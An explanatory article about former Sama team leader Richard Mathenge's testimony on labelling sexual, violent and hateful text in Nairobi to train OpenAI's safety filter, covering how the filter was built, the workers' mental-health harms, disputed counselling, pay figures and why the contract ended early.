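# Richard Mathenge's account of labelling harmful text for OpenAI at Sama

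## Who is Richard Mathenge, and what was the labelling for?

Richard Mathenge is a Kenyan labour organiser and a former team leader at Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Between November 2021 and March 2022, Sama's Nairobi staff read sexual, violent and hateful passages for OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and labelled each one by category. OpenAI used the labels to train a safety filter, a model that recognises harmful text so that software can block or remove it. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. From May 2023 Mathenge spoke publicly about the work, the pay and the early end of the contract, and that September TIME magazine put him on its first list of influential people in AI, as Musau reported in *Kenya's Richard Mathenge makes Time Magazine's list of 100 most influential people* (2023).

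Press accounts of Sama tend to treat two kinds of work as one. Data labelling, or annotation, means assigning a category to an image or a text so that an AI system can learn from the example. Content moderation means reviewing material to find and remove whatever is illegal or breaks a platform's rules. Sama's staff also did this work, for Facebook. Mathenge's team labelled text and did not remove posts from any website. Reporters usually call the text labellers moderators, and so does Mathenge, who introduced himself to Hendrix as a former "ChatGPT content moderator" in *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa* (2023).

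### From customer service to Sama

Mathenge grew up in Nairobi and took a degree in public relations at Africa Nazarene University, according to the biography accompanying his 2024 documentary, *Data Workers Organizing*. He graduated in 2018 and had worked in customer service for years when he applied to Sama in 2021. Kantrowitz (2023), in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, reports that Sama first had him label LiDAR images for self-driving cars. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses, and he marked the people, vehicles and other objects in each scene so that a driving system could learn to recognise them. When that project finished, Sama moved him to OpenAI's. He told Kantrowitz that finding work at all in Kenya during the pandemic was "a blessing in itself".

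According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 450*, work on the OpenAI project began in November 2021, Sama told staff in February 2022 that it was ending, and the last labels went to OpenAI in March. Mathenge's biography lists two years at Sama, as an annotator and then a team leader, so the labelling he is known for took up only a few months of his time there.

As a team leader, Mathenge supervised a group of labellers, and he described himself to Hendrix as a bridge between the company and his team. At first he saw no need to read the passages himself, but he later chose to so that he would know at first hand what his staff were dealing with. His account therefore combines his own experience with what his team told him.

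Mathenge probably led the team that handled sexual content. Perrigo (2023) found in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that Sama had split around three dozen workers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Kantrowitz names Mophat Okinyi as a quality analyst (someone who checked the labellers' work) on Mathenge's team. Okinyi has said elsewhere that he worked on the sexual content.

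Sama began as a non-profit. Its founder, Leila Janah, wanted to bring what she called "dignified work" to poor communities in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Lean Startup's *AI's Human Backbone*, and its clients came to include Microsoft, Google, Ford and Walmart. Perrigo reported that by the time of the OpenAI project, Sama employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India, marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. An article that Longreads excerpted says Sama's Nairobi business dates to 2015 and recruited in the city's informal settlements, including 500 workers from Kibera. Mathenge, a graduate with an office career, was not especially typical of the workers that article describes.

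Mathenge fits the reporter Karen Hao's explanation of why American technology companies go to Kenya, which she gave in The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023). Hao said that wages are low and unemployment is high, and that the country has good internet and an educated workforce that speaks English, a legacy of colonial rule. English was nearly a requirement for this project because OpenAI was building the filter mainly for English, and only about 5% of the training samples it later described were in any other language.

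### How the labels became a filter

OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, on hundreds of billions of words from the internet, and it readily produced violent, sexist and racist text. By Perrigo's account, hundreds of people would have needed decades to clean the training data by hand. OpenAI therefore copied Facebook's approach of training a model on labelled examples of harmful text so that it could detect new ones. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees had contributed to such a detector, which the company eventually built into ChatGPT to screen what it writes. The spokesperson added that the work had also helped to remove harmful text from training data.

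In August 2022, Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI published *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which explains how they built a filter of this kind. They thank "data workers" and refer to "data vendors" but never name Sama, so nobody outside the companies can tell which of their labels came from Nairobi. The Journal's podcast nonetheless relies on an OpenAI research paper to explain where Sama's passages came from, and the categories Mathenge remembers are close to those in *A Holistic Approach*.

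Collecting the text was hard because the worst material is rare. In a sample of prompts users sent to OpenAI's models, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats. Markov and colleagues drew on public datasets, web pages, and customer traffic with personal details masked. For subjects with too few real examples, they had GPT-3 write passages from templates. The Wall Street Journal likewise reported that people had written some of the passages sent to Kenya and AI systems had generated others, and that OpenAI's researchers reviewed them before sending them.

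A labeller then read each passage and gave it a category. The published scheme grades the three largest categories by severity:

| Category | Grades, from most to least severe |
| --- | --- |
| Sexual content | S3: involves minors. S2: acts that could be illegal in real life. S1: erotic but legal. S0: medical, educational or otherwise non-erotic |
| Hateful content | H2: threats or calls for violence. H1: derogatory stereotypes, or support for hateful statements. H0: neutral mentions of a group, or hate speech quoted for comment |
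| Violence | V2: extremely graphic. V1: threats or support for violence. V0: neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | One grade only |
| Harassment | One grade only |

Passages graded 0 are acceptable, and the filter needs them as examples of what to let through. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that his team could choose among child sexual abuse material, erotic content, illegal content, nonsexual content and some other options. These categories closely match S3 down to S0. The match is not conclusive, because a February 2022 billing document that Perrigo reviewed, for a separate batch of images, uses different codes, such as "C4" for child sexual abuse. OpenAI's scheme evidently varied between projects or changed over time.

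Labellers disagree about borderline cases, and inconsistent labels make the model harder to train. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to go over ambiguous passages, then revised their instructions. They also audited the labels in each category by taking ten passages that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the model rated as probably harmful, and comparing the labellers' answers with those of an OpenAI auditor. At Sama, quality analysts like Okinyi also checked the labels. Perrigo found a Sama document in which a labeller had asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story with ambiguous consent counted as sexual violence, but the document doesn't include an answer.

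OpenAI's team started with a small GPT model already trained on general text. They replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with eight small networks. Five score a passage for the five main categories, and three score it for the most serious grades, S3, H2 and V2. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the human labels. Software can then run a passage through the model and block anything that scores too high.

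The team then used each version of the filter to find material for the next. The filter scored new customer traffic, and the researchers sent three kinds of passages for labelling: a random sample, a sample the filter rated as harmful, and passages with borderline scores. To test this method, which they call active learning, they started from 6,000 labelled examples and ran three rounds, each time picking about 2,000 passages out of 500,000. With random picking, 3.4% of the passages were harmful in some way and 1.5% had sexual content. With active learning, those shares were about 40% and 25.5%. The filter gets more harmful examples from the same amount of labelling, but the labellers have to read far more harmful text. It is not known whether OpenAI selected the passages for Sama in this way, but if it did, that would partly explain why the workers remember so little harmless text.

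The filter improved most when Markov and colleagues added real passages that people had labelled. They scored versions of it on a measure where 1 means that it finds all the harmful passages without false alarms. Trained on about 90,000 public examples, the filter scored 0.70 for sexual content and 0.42 for hateful content. Another 69,000 synthetic examples raised these scores to 0.73 and 0.55. Adding 60,000 labelled passages from real traffic then raised them to 0.94 and 0.84. OpenAI has kept this approach, and its *Omni moderation information for developers* describes the training data for its September 2024 moderation model in much the same terms.

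### Was it RLHF?

Kantrowitz describes the work as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as does the summary of the accompanying interview, Big Technology Podcast's *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Was Traumatizing*. But RLHF is a different process. In RLHF, people judge a chatbot's own answers, typically by saying which of two is better, and training then shifts the chatbot towards the kind of answer they prefer. A filter is a separate model that checks text. The one that Markov and colleagues built only produces scores and cannot write text.

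The evidence suggests that the labels were used to train a filter. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that they went into a detector, and the workers who spoke to the Journal describe reading and sorting passages, not comparing answers. Kantrowitz himself describes workers choosing a category for a passage from a fixed list, which is filter training. His mistake is understandable, since both processes depend on human judgement and both made ChatGPT safer to use.

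The only testimony on the other side comes from Mathenge. He told Hendrix that the job was to train the chatbot to work with toxic text. Hendrix asked whether this had involved giving ChatGPT adversarial prompts, which are inputs designed to provoke a bad answer, and Mathenge replied, "Absolutely. Yes." That would be red-teaming, which is neither labelling nor RLHF. It is hard to give the reply much weight, because Hendrix had supplied the description in the question and Sama delivered its last labels eight months before ChatGPT was released. The workers also knew very little about what they were helping to build. Those who spoke to the Wall Street Journal did not know at first that OpenAI was the client. Mathenge's team may have tried out prompts, but none of his colleagues has described doing so, and Markov and colleagues say that they did their red-teaming internally.

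### Where he has testified

Mathenge's public statements are spread over about a year, and they differ in how directly they carry his own words:

- **May 2023:** Kantrowitz published his article in the newsletter Big Technology on 19 May, and other outlets reprinted it. Mathenge also gave a full interview to the Big Technology Podcast.
- **July 2023:** He and three other former Sama workers petitioned Kenya's parliament, as Musau reported.
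- **August 2023:** The Guardian ran an article on the Kenyan workers and the toll of training AI models. Tech Worker Community Africa, a group that Mathenge co-founded, includes it in a list of press coverage, although the list does not identify the workers whom the newspaper quoted.
- **September 2023:** He spoke briefly to TIME for its list of influential people in AI.
- **December 2023:** Hendrix published a transcript of a conversation with him and three others, which is the longest account in his own words in print.
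- **2024:** He made his documentary for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a collection of workers' own accounts of their jobs.

TIME's January 2023 investigation, which first made the project public, does not belong on this list. Perrigo interviewed four Sama employees on condition of anonymity. One of them described a passage that closely resembles one Mathenge later described to Kantrowitz. That employee may have been Mathenge, but members of the same team could easily have read the same text.

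Mathenge does not appear in The Wall Street Journal's podcast of 11 July 2023, but it features a Sama team leader whose career could be mistaken for his. That man labelled street scenes before moving to the OpenAI project, and says he answered a LinkedIn advertisement for a team leader. The transcript calls him "Bill Mullina", apparently a misspelling of Bill Mulinya. The other workers in the episode are Okinyi and Alex Kairu, whose names the transcript also gets wrong.

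Later that month the Journal published an article by Hao, "Cleaning Up ChatGPT Takes Heavy Toll on Human Workers". A summary of it in The Asia Business Daily's *Worst Experience... Trauma from Grotesque Content, Another Harm of AI Popularity* names no worker, and its only quotation, about the worst work experience, resembles what Kairu said on the podcast. The blurb for a related audio item, The Wall Street Journal's *The Human Toll of Making ChatGPT Safe for Users* (2023), mentions only "some quality analysts", which was Okinyi's job, not Mathenge's. Hao may also have interviewed Mathenge, but there is no confirmation that he gave the Journal any testimony, and the quotations from its podcast are from his three colleagues.

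## What does Mathenge say the work was like?

According to Kantrowitz, Mathenge began the OpenAI project thinking he had landed the perfect job, one that was meaningful and had a future. He led a team that read and labelled sexual text nine hours a day, five days a week. Mathenge said that several passages described the rape of children and that one involved an animal. He refused to describe others, calling them "unimaginable".

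Mathenge's hours match what other workers have said. The employees Perrigo interviewed also worked nine-hour shifts. Okinyi described eight hours of reading to The Wall Street Journal, and the other hour may have been breaks. The number of passages read each day is much less certain. Kantrowitz doesn't give one for Mathenge's team, and other people's figures range from 70 to more than 700.

### How many passages a day?

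Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to read and label between 150 and 250 passages per shift. A Sama spokesperson said that the company asked for 70. The Wall Street Journal reported that workers might read hundreds a day, and Okinyi said in a later interview that he could classify more than 700 "texts and paragraphs" in a day. Spread over nine hours, these figures imply very different jobs:

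| Who gave the figure | Passages per day | Average time for each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sama's spokesperson | 70 | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Three employees, to Perrigo | 150 to 250 | 2 to 4 minutes |
| The Wall Street Journal | "Hundreds" | Under 3 minutes |
| Okinyi | More than 700 | Under 50 seconds |

Much of the gap probably comes from the length of the passages, which grew during the project from no more than two sentences to as much as five or six paragraphs, according to The Wall Street Journal. Perrigo gives a range from around 100 words to well over 1,000. An adult typically reads about 240 words a minute, so 700 passages of two sentences would take roughly two hours to read. But 250 passages of 1,000 words would take more than 17 hours, which is impossible in a shift. The high counts must therefore come from days when most of the text was short, though none of these figures is dated.

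Okinyi may also have counted every paragraph separately, in which case 700 paragraphs would make up between about 115 and 140 of the longest passages, slightly below the range that Perrigo's sources gave. He was a quality analyst, and checking someone else's label may be quicker than choosing one. He was also describing how much he could get through, and may have had his busiest days in mind.

None of this explains Sama's figure of 70. Perrigo's three sources were also describing what the company expected of them, so they and the spokesperson disagree about the target itself, not just about whether people exceeded it to earn commission, which Sama paid partly for speed. Sama may have lowered the target as the passages got longer. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets. If that is true, any target came from Sama. For an ordinary labeller I would trust 150 to 250 most,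 because three people who did the work gave that range and the time per passage is plausible.

Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT’s AI content filters devastated workers’ mental health* summarises Perrigo's investigation and adds that employees told TIME they worked far beyond their assigned hours. This looks like a mistake, because Perrigo's article doesn't contain that allegation and Mathenge's nine hours a day don't support it.

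### How the team changed

As a team leader, Mathenge watched other people do the work. "I can tell when my team is not doing well," he told Kantrowitz. He saw people withdraw and lose interest in coming to work, and took these as signs that they were "not ready to engage with such wordings". He gave no count of absences or of people who asked to leave the project, so it is hard to tell how many of his staff he meant.

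Kantrowitz writes that the job left Mathenge scarred, but the quotations in the article describe his team's distress and mention no symptoms of his own. He probably came closest to making a medical claim in the petition of July 2023. Citizen Digital's *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* names its four signatories as Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya. They wrote that the work had given them severe mental illnesses, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), paranoia, depression, anxiety and insomnia. Because they made the claim as a group, it doesn't show which of these conditions Mathenge had.

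Two of his co-signatories have described their symptoms in detail. Each team at Sama read one kind of material all day, and the two men's symptoms closely match what their teams read. Kairu, who labelled violent text, told The Wall Street Journal that he had nightmares and became afraid of people, and that the sight of a fork or a razor blade made him imagine someone cutting himself. He had been outgoing before the project, but during it he avoided company and asked his brother to stay with him at night because he was afraid of waking up screaming.

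Okinyi worked on sexual content, and he told the Journal that he began avoiding his young stepdaughter because seeing her brought back what he had read. He told Kantrowitz that he had insomnia, depression and panic attacks. His wife left him in 2022, saying that he had changed. She declined to comment to the Journal, so the link between the work and the end of the marriage is based on his account. Mathenge has often appeared with Okinyi and Kairu, but it was Kairu who described the nightmares and Okinyi whose marriage ended.

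In an interview for Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), Perrigo said that he was used to Facebook moderators, who watch videos and look at images, and that it took him a while to understand how reading text could be traumatic. One of his sources explained that after weeks and months of reading it, the content "seeps into your brain". Okinyi and Mulinya both told the Journal that they could not read a passage without picturing it.

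### Is this typical?

Recent research suggests that the harm Mathenge describes is common in this kind of work, though far from universal. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators at outsourcing companies, recruiting them in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also studied 45 people in the United States, some moderators and the rest data labellers and technical support staff who did not expect to see much graphic material. In both groups of moderators, about 26% scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD, and between 42% and 49% scored above the cut-off for depression.

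In clinical interviews with the American group, the moderators had much more severe PTSD symptoms than the data labellers, by 1.5 standard deviations, and were about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. These estimates are rough because only 45 people took part. The study included the data labellers for comparison, as workers with little exposure to distressing content. Mathenge's team were also data labellers by job title, but their exposure was closer to the moderators'. Gauthier and colleagues define a moderator as anyone who spends at least six hours a week judging potentially distressing content, including text, for removal from a product. Mathenge's staff were not removing anything, but they spent far more than six hours a week on such material.

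Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. The high response rate matters because moderators harmed by the work may be more likely to answer a survey. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. Those who saw distressing content every day were worse off than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Only 29% of the sample saw such content daily, whereas labelling it was the whole job for Mathenge's team.

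Neither study recruited specifically in Kenya, and surveys like these cannot prove that the work caused the illness. The studies also give reason for caution about the press accounts. All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, but if the Nairobi labellers resembled the moderators in these studies, many would not have had clinical levels of symptoms, and those people have had less reason to talk to reporters. More than half of Spence and DeMarco's sample had moved into moderation from customer support, a background close to Mathenge's, and half of those said the change had improved their wellbeing.

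Workers in Kenya on projects for Meta and OpenAI have also told CBS News that the material harmed their mental health. A reviewer called Aman, interviewed for AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, said that repeated exposure to violent conflict material can have lasting effects, especially when it concerns the moderator's own community.

### The counsellor

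Mathenge is most critical of the counselling that Sama offered. "At some point, the counselor reported," he told Kantrowitz, "but you could tell he was not professional." The man asked questions such as "What is your name?" and "How do you find your work?", and Mathenge concluded that he wasn't qualified. Okinyi similarly told The Wall Street Journal that after a full day of reading, he would have a session of 30 minutes or an hour in which the counsellor asked how his day had been or what his plans were.

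The four employees who spoke to Perrigo said the counselling sessions didn't help and were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could only attend in groups. One said they had repeatedly asked to see a counsellor alone, and Sama's management had refused.

Sama disputes this. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that employees could have both individual and group sessions at any time with "professionally-trained and licensed mental health therapists". The company later told The Wall Street Journal that it had also provided prayer and meditation rooms, and that its leadership had been unaware of the project's psychological impact. It did not respond to Kantrowitz.

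The workers' own statements don't entirely agree either. ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition* quotes the four petitioners as saying that "we were not afforded psychosocial support" at any time during the contract. But two months earlier, Mathenge had described a counsellor who did turn up. The petitioners may have meant that they received no meaningful support, which would fit everything else they have said. Taken literally, though, their statement contradicts Mathenge's account, which is better evidence because it is earlier and more specific.

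So some kind of counselling service existed, and the dispute is about its quality and how easily people could use it. Sama's published replies don't include the therapists' qualifications or the number of individual sessions they held, which would do a lot to settle this. Mathenge was judging the counsellor by the counsellor's questions. A licensed therapist might well start a first meeting by asking someone's name, but the complaint carries more weight because Okinyi remembered the same sort of small talk.

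Better counselling might not have been enough. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, the distress that comes from exposure to other people's suffering. But their general distress and wellbeing did not differ significantly from those of colleagues who did not use it. Gauthier and colleagues found that moderators who thought their workplace cared less about wellness tended to be more depressed. A company that offers therapy but leaves people too busy to attend could easily seem not to care.

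Sama's statement that its leaders did not know is hard to assess. Mathenge noticed that his team was struggling, but it isn't clear whom he told or whether his concerns reached the executives. The leaders had reason to expect trouble. Sama paid the labellers a bonus because the text was explicit. Citizen Digital reports that in 2019 Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts for Sama, started a group that tried to negotiate over pay and mental health care. The leaders had therefore heard about the problem before, even if nobody told them about the OpenAI teams.

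### Could the workers refuse?

Sama had assigned Mathenge to the project, and during the pandemic he was glad to have any job. Kantrowitz writes that weighing the downsides beforehand sounded like a luxury to Mathenge. Citizen Digital reports that he and his co-signatories also said in the petition that their temporary contracts did not sufficiently describe the job.

OpenAI believed the workers had more protection than this. It told both Perrigo and Kantrowitz that its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, let people opt out of any work without penalty, limited their exposure to explicit content and gave sensitive material to specially trained staff. The company did not say how it had checked this, what the limit on exposure was, or whether anyone had ever opted out.

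Labellers who opted out would presumably have lost their bonus for explicit content, since Perrigo reports that most labellers lost it when the project ended and they moved to other work at Sama. The claim about training has some support. Okinyi has said that he passed tests and then had two weeks of training, but he didn't say whether it prepared people for the distress or only taught them how to choose a label.

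It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of the workers' conditions. In the statement published by Big Technology Podcast, the company says it found out in "February of 2021" and immediately asked Sama for more information. The labelling began nine months after that date, so OpenAI almost certainly meant February 2022, when the teams had been reading for about three months and Sama was about to end the work.

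### Pride in the result

Despite this, Mathenge told Kantrowitz that he and his team were "very proud" of what they had achieved. Kantrowitz noted that ChatGPT was by then refusing to write the kind of scenes the team had labelled. Okinyi is also proud, but he told The Wall Street Journal that he keeps asking himself whether his input was "worth what I received in return".

OpenAI has praised the work in similar terms. In its July 2023 reply to ITWeb Africa, it acknowledged the work was challenging, called the annotators' efforts "immensely valuable" and said such work should be done "humanely and willingly". It also said it sets and shares its own wellness standards for annotators. It did not respond to the petitioners' specific claims about illness and missing support, or say whether those standards had applied to Sama's teams in 2021.

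## How much were the workers paid, and why did the contract end early?

Mathenge told Kantrowitz that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, and sometimes less, which is the lowest figure anyone has given. Perrigo, who had seen workers' payslips, reported take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama said it was $1.46 to $3.74. OpenAI paid Sama a service fee of $12.50 an hour.

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The monthly amounts below assume a 45-hour week, which comes to about 195 hours a month.

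| Source | Pay per hour | Tax and bonuses | Grade | Per month | Share of the fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathenge, to Kantrowitz | About $1, sometimes less | Not stated | "He and his colleagues" | $195 | 8% |
| Perrigo | $1.32 to $1.44 | After tax, with bonuses | Agents, the junior labellers | $257 to $281 | 11% to 12% |
| Perrigo | Up to $2 | After tax, if they met all targets | Quality analysts | Up to $390 | 16% |
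| Sama, to Perrigo | $1.46 to $3.74 | After tax; bonuses not stated | Not stated | $285 to $729 | 12% to 30% |
| The Wall Street Journal | About $1.50 to $3.75 | Not stated | "People on the team" | $293 to $731 | 12% to 30% |

### Why Mathenge's figure is lower

Three employees told Perrigo that agents had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month. Over 195 hours, that is 87 cents an hour, which would explain the figure of "about $1, sometimes less".

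Agents received a bonus of around $70 a month for working with explicit text. This brought their monthly pay to $240, or $1.23 an hour, still slightly less than Perrigo's minimum of $1.32. Perrigo may have counted fewer hours, since $240 spread over 20 nine-hour shifts is $1.33 an hour. Basic pay alone would then be 94 cents an hour, so Mathenge's figure is consistent with either number of hours.

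It is less clear whose pay Mathenge was describing. As a team leader he presumably earned more than the agents he supervised, but Perrigo gives no rate for team leaders. The narrower claim in the summary of Mathenge's interview with Big Technology Podcast is that his team members earned $1 an hour "in some cases". The figure probably describes the agents' basic pay, and Mathenge's own salary is unknown.

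### How far apart are the two sides?

Sama and its critics hardly disagree about what the most junior workers earned. Sama's lowest hourly figure is only two cents above the most that Perrigo says an agent could take home. The two sides differ mainly over the top of the range, and Sama's spokesperson declined to tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74.

The range in the Journal is probably Sama's own range, rounded, rather than independent support for Sama. Hao reported the Journal story, and SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to her 2025 book, quotes her as giving exactly $1.46 to $3.74.

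Two days after Perrigo's article came out, Sama told Quartz that it paid between 26,600 and 40,000 shillings ($210 to $323) a month. Over 195 hours, this is $1.08 to $1.66 an hour, so the top of the monthly range is less than half the top of Sama's hourly range. Sama may have left team leaders or bonuses out of the monthly figures. An agent's $240 falls inside the monthly range, which is another reason to think Perrigo's figures for agents are about right.

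CBS News later reported pay of $1.50 to $2 an hour for this kind of work, and a former Sama worker, Wambalo, said this was before tax. The range covers AI outsourcing work in general, so it doesn't show what the OpenAI teams earned.

### Was it a living wage?

A Sama spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had used a recognised formula to determine a living wage, though the podcast doesn't name the formula. The company told Quartz that its pay was "more than double the minimum wage in Kenya".

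But Kenya has no universal minimum wage. Perrigo used the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour at the time, more than an agent's take-home pay. The comparison is slightly unfair to Sama if the receptionist's minimum is before tax. Sama must have had a much lower minimum in mind. If 26,600 shillings is more than double that minimum, the minimum was below 13,300 shillings, or roughly $105 a month. A receptionist working 195 hours at $1.52 would earn $296. The receptionist seems the better comparison for office workers who needed good English.

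Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* called $1.32 an hour "pretty decent" for Kenya and compared it to the pay of a secretary or school teacher. However, the legal minimum for receptionists was $1.52.

Sama's claims about pay have varied. Its chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, wrote that it paid "fair local wages that are above minimum wage". A later statement on Sama's website said its content moderators had earned three times the minimum wage and twice the living wage. An agent's basic salary would be twice the living wage only if a person could live in Nairobi on 10,500 shillings, or about $85, a month. Even with the explicit-content bonus, the living wage could be no more than $120. But Sama was defending its treatment of moderators in general, and may not have been counting the OpenAI labellers.

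Hourly rates also leave out benefits. Gonzalez listed medical cover, holiday pay and sick pay, and Sama told Quartz that it provided a pension and meals. Sama hasn't put a value on any of these.

Fairwork, a University of Oxford research project that scores companies on working conditions, later assessed Sama independently and initially gave it no points. After Sama supplied more evidence and made 24 changes to its policies and practices, Fairwork (2023) raised the score to 5 out of 10 and found that Sama paid a living wage for all hours worked. In a follow-up, Fairwork (2025) again found gaps on the living wage. Neither the initial zero, which was partly due to missing evidence, nor the 2023 finding shows whether pay was adequate in 2021.

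### Where the rest of the $12.50 went

OpenAI told Kantrowitz that it believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour. Its spokesman told the Journal that the company had not known the workers were getting a small fraction of that. Sama told Perrigo that the fee covered all its costs, including infrastructure and the salaries and benefits of the labellers and their "fully-dedicated quality assurance analysts and team leaders". Okinyi and Mathenge were among these analysts and team leaders, so the fee also covered their pay.

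OpenAI probably did not expect the whole fee to reach the workers, since any outsourcing company has costs and wants a profit. But it could easily have been unaware of how Sama divided it. OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for managing pay, and neither he nor the Journal reports that OpenAI ever asked what the workers earned.

The contract totals suggest that the hourly comparison may understate the workers' share of what OpenAI paid. OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000, and after they ended early it put their value at "about $150,000". At $12.50 an hour, $150,000 would cover 12,000 hours of work. Three dozen people working full time would finish that in less than two months, but the project lasted four or five. Either Sama did not bill OpenAI for every hour, or many of the workers spent only part of that time on the project.

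If all three dozen worked throughout, paying each $240 a month for four months would have cost about $35,000, or 23% of what OpenAI says the contracts were worth. That is about twice the share calculated from an agent's hourly pay. The share would be smaller if they joined in stages. This rough estimate leaves out the higher salaries of analysts and team leaders.

### How the contract ended

The contracts would have run for a year. Perrigo and the AI Incident Database give most of the dates:

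- **November 2021:** The text labelling began.
- **February 2022:** Sama started a pilot project to collect images for OpenAI and delivered a first batch of 1,400.
- **14 February:** TIME published an investigation into Sama's treatment of its Facebook moderators.
- **17 February:** Gonzalez told senior executives on Slack, "We are going to be winding down the OpenAI work."
- **Late February:** Sama's human resources staff told the labellers.
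- **March:** Sama delivered its last labels, eight months early.

Sama told the Journal that it had cancelled the contract after five months because of a dispute with OpenAI over a related project. That project was evidently the image pilot, which Perrigo says appears to have had nothing to do with ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted sexual and violent images, and some of those Sama collected were illegal under American law. The billing document lists images in categories C4 (child sexual abuse), C3 (rape and sexual slavery) and V3 (graphic death or injury). OpenAI paid $787.50 for the batch, which is exactly 63 hours at $12.50, so Sama probably charged the same rate as for the text.

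The companies disagree about who caused the problem. Sama said that the original agreement did not mention illegal content and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" covering "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. Sama's East African team complained to executives, who ended the pilot and gave notice that Sama would end its other work for OpenAI. OpenAI said that there had been a miscommunication and that it had never meant Sama to collect anything in C4. It said it had told Sama this as soon as Sama raised the matter.

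OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. The company first confirmed receiving images that included C4, then said it could not confirm this because nobody there had opened the files. Perhaps it was relying on Sama's labels the first time. C4 was also the only category it disowned, whereas Sama spoke of illegal "categories" in the plural. Sama seems to have accepted some blame, since it dismissed the employees who had handled the request without proper vetting. The instructions would show which company is right, but neither has published them.

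### The other explanations

Sama's workers heard different reasons for the contract's early end. One told Perrigo that the company had said it didn't want to expose them to such content again. Four said their managers had blamed TIME's Facebook investigation. The timing supports their account, since Gonzalez's message came three days after TIME published the investigation. Sama was also losing business over the story. A Lufthansa subsidiary asked Sama to remove evidence of their relationship from its website, then stopped working with the company.

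Concern for the staff is the least convincing explanation for the contract's early end. If Sama's leaders really were unaware of the labellers' distress, they can hardly have ended the project because of it. They may have ended it because of the images, or because of what the Facebook moderators had told TIME.

The image dispute explains why Sama dropped OpenAI but went on moderating for Facebook for another year, while concern for staff and bad publicity do not. Money may also have mattered, because the Facebook contract was worth $3.9 million and OpenAI's about $200,000. Most likely, Sama left because of the images and did so sooner because of the Facebook story. But the date of the East African team's complaint isn't public, and if it came before 14 February, Sama might have left even without the Facebook story.

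Sama has since played down the episode, saying in The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* that it "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". That describes the image work fairly well, but the text labelling lasted about five months and OpenAI used the results.

### Were the workers left without an income?

According to Citizen Digital, Mathenge and his co-signatories said in the petition that the abrupt end of the contract had sent them home when they were already ill. Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* reports that they also said Sama had let them go without paying everything it owed them. The article doesn't specify the unpaid amount or what it was for.

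Other evidence suggests that the four kept working at Sama. The Journal reported that Okinyi, Kairu and Mulinya all moved to other projects there and left at the end of 2022. It does not mention Mathenge, but according to his biography he worked at the company for two years, and he did not apply until 2021. He therefore probably stayed well beyond March 2022 and still had an income after the OpenAI work stopped.

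One conflicting report, SuperSummary's study guide to Hao's book, says that Sama suddenly laid Okinyi off in March 2022. Hao was also the reporter on the Journal's podcast, so the guide may wrongly present the end of the project as the end of Okinyi's job.

The petition may still be accurate about other people, because the four men wrote on behalf of the wider moderation team and Perrigo found that some of the labellers lost their jobs. Agents who moved to other work at Sama lost $70 of their $240, a pay cut of 29%. One labeller recalled that when Sama said it was ending the project to protect them, the workers replied that "it was a way to provide for our families".

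### Sama leaves content moderation

On 10 January 2023, eight days before Perrigo's investigation of the OpenAI project came out, Sama announced that it would stop all work with sensitive content. It blamed the "current economic climate", according to TIME, and said that about 3% of its staff would lose their jobs. Sama also told Perrigo that it had made a "strategic decision" to focus on labelling images for computer vision. Sama says that moderation made up less than 4% of its business and that its last moderation contract ended on 31 March 2023. The exit may not have been complete or permanent, because *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract* (Nzomo, 2026) describes a later contract with Facebook's owner as including content moderation.

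Some coverage confused the end of Sama's OpenAI work with the end of its Facebook contract. Gizmodo's *'That Was Torture;' OpenAI Reportedly Relied on Low-Paid Kenyan Laborers* (2023) reported that the January announcement had cancelled Sama's remaining work for OpenAI, but that work had stopped ten months earlier. Quartz reported in a headline that OpenAI had underpaid 200 Kenyans and then sacked them. About 200 people lost their jobs when the Facebook contract ended, but only three dozen to 50 had worked on OpenAI's text, and Sama, not OpenAI, employed them.

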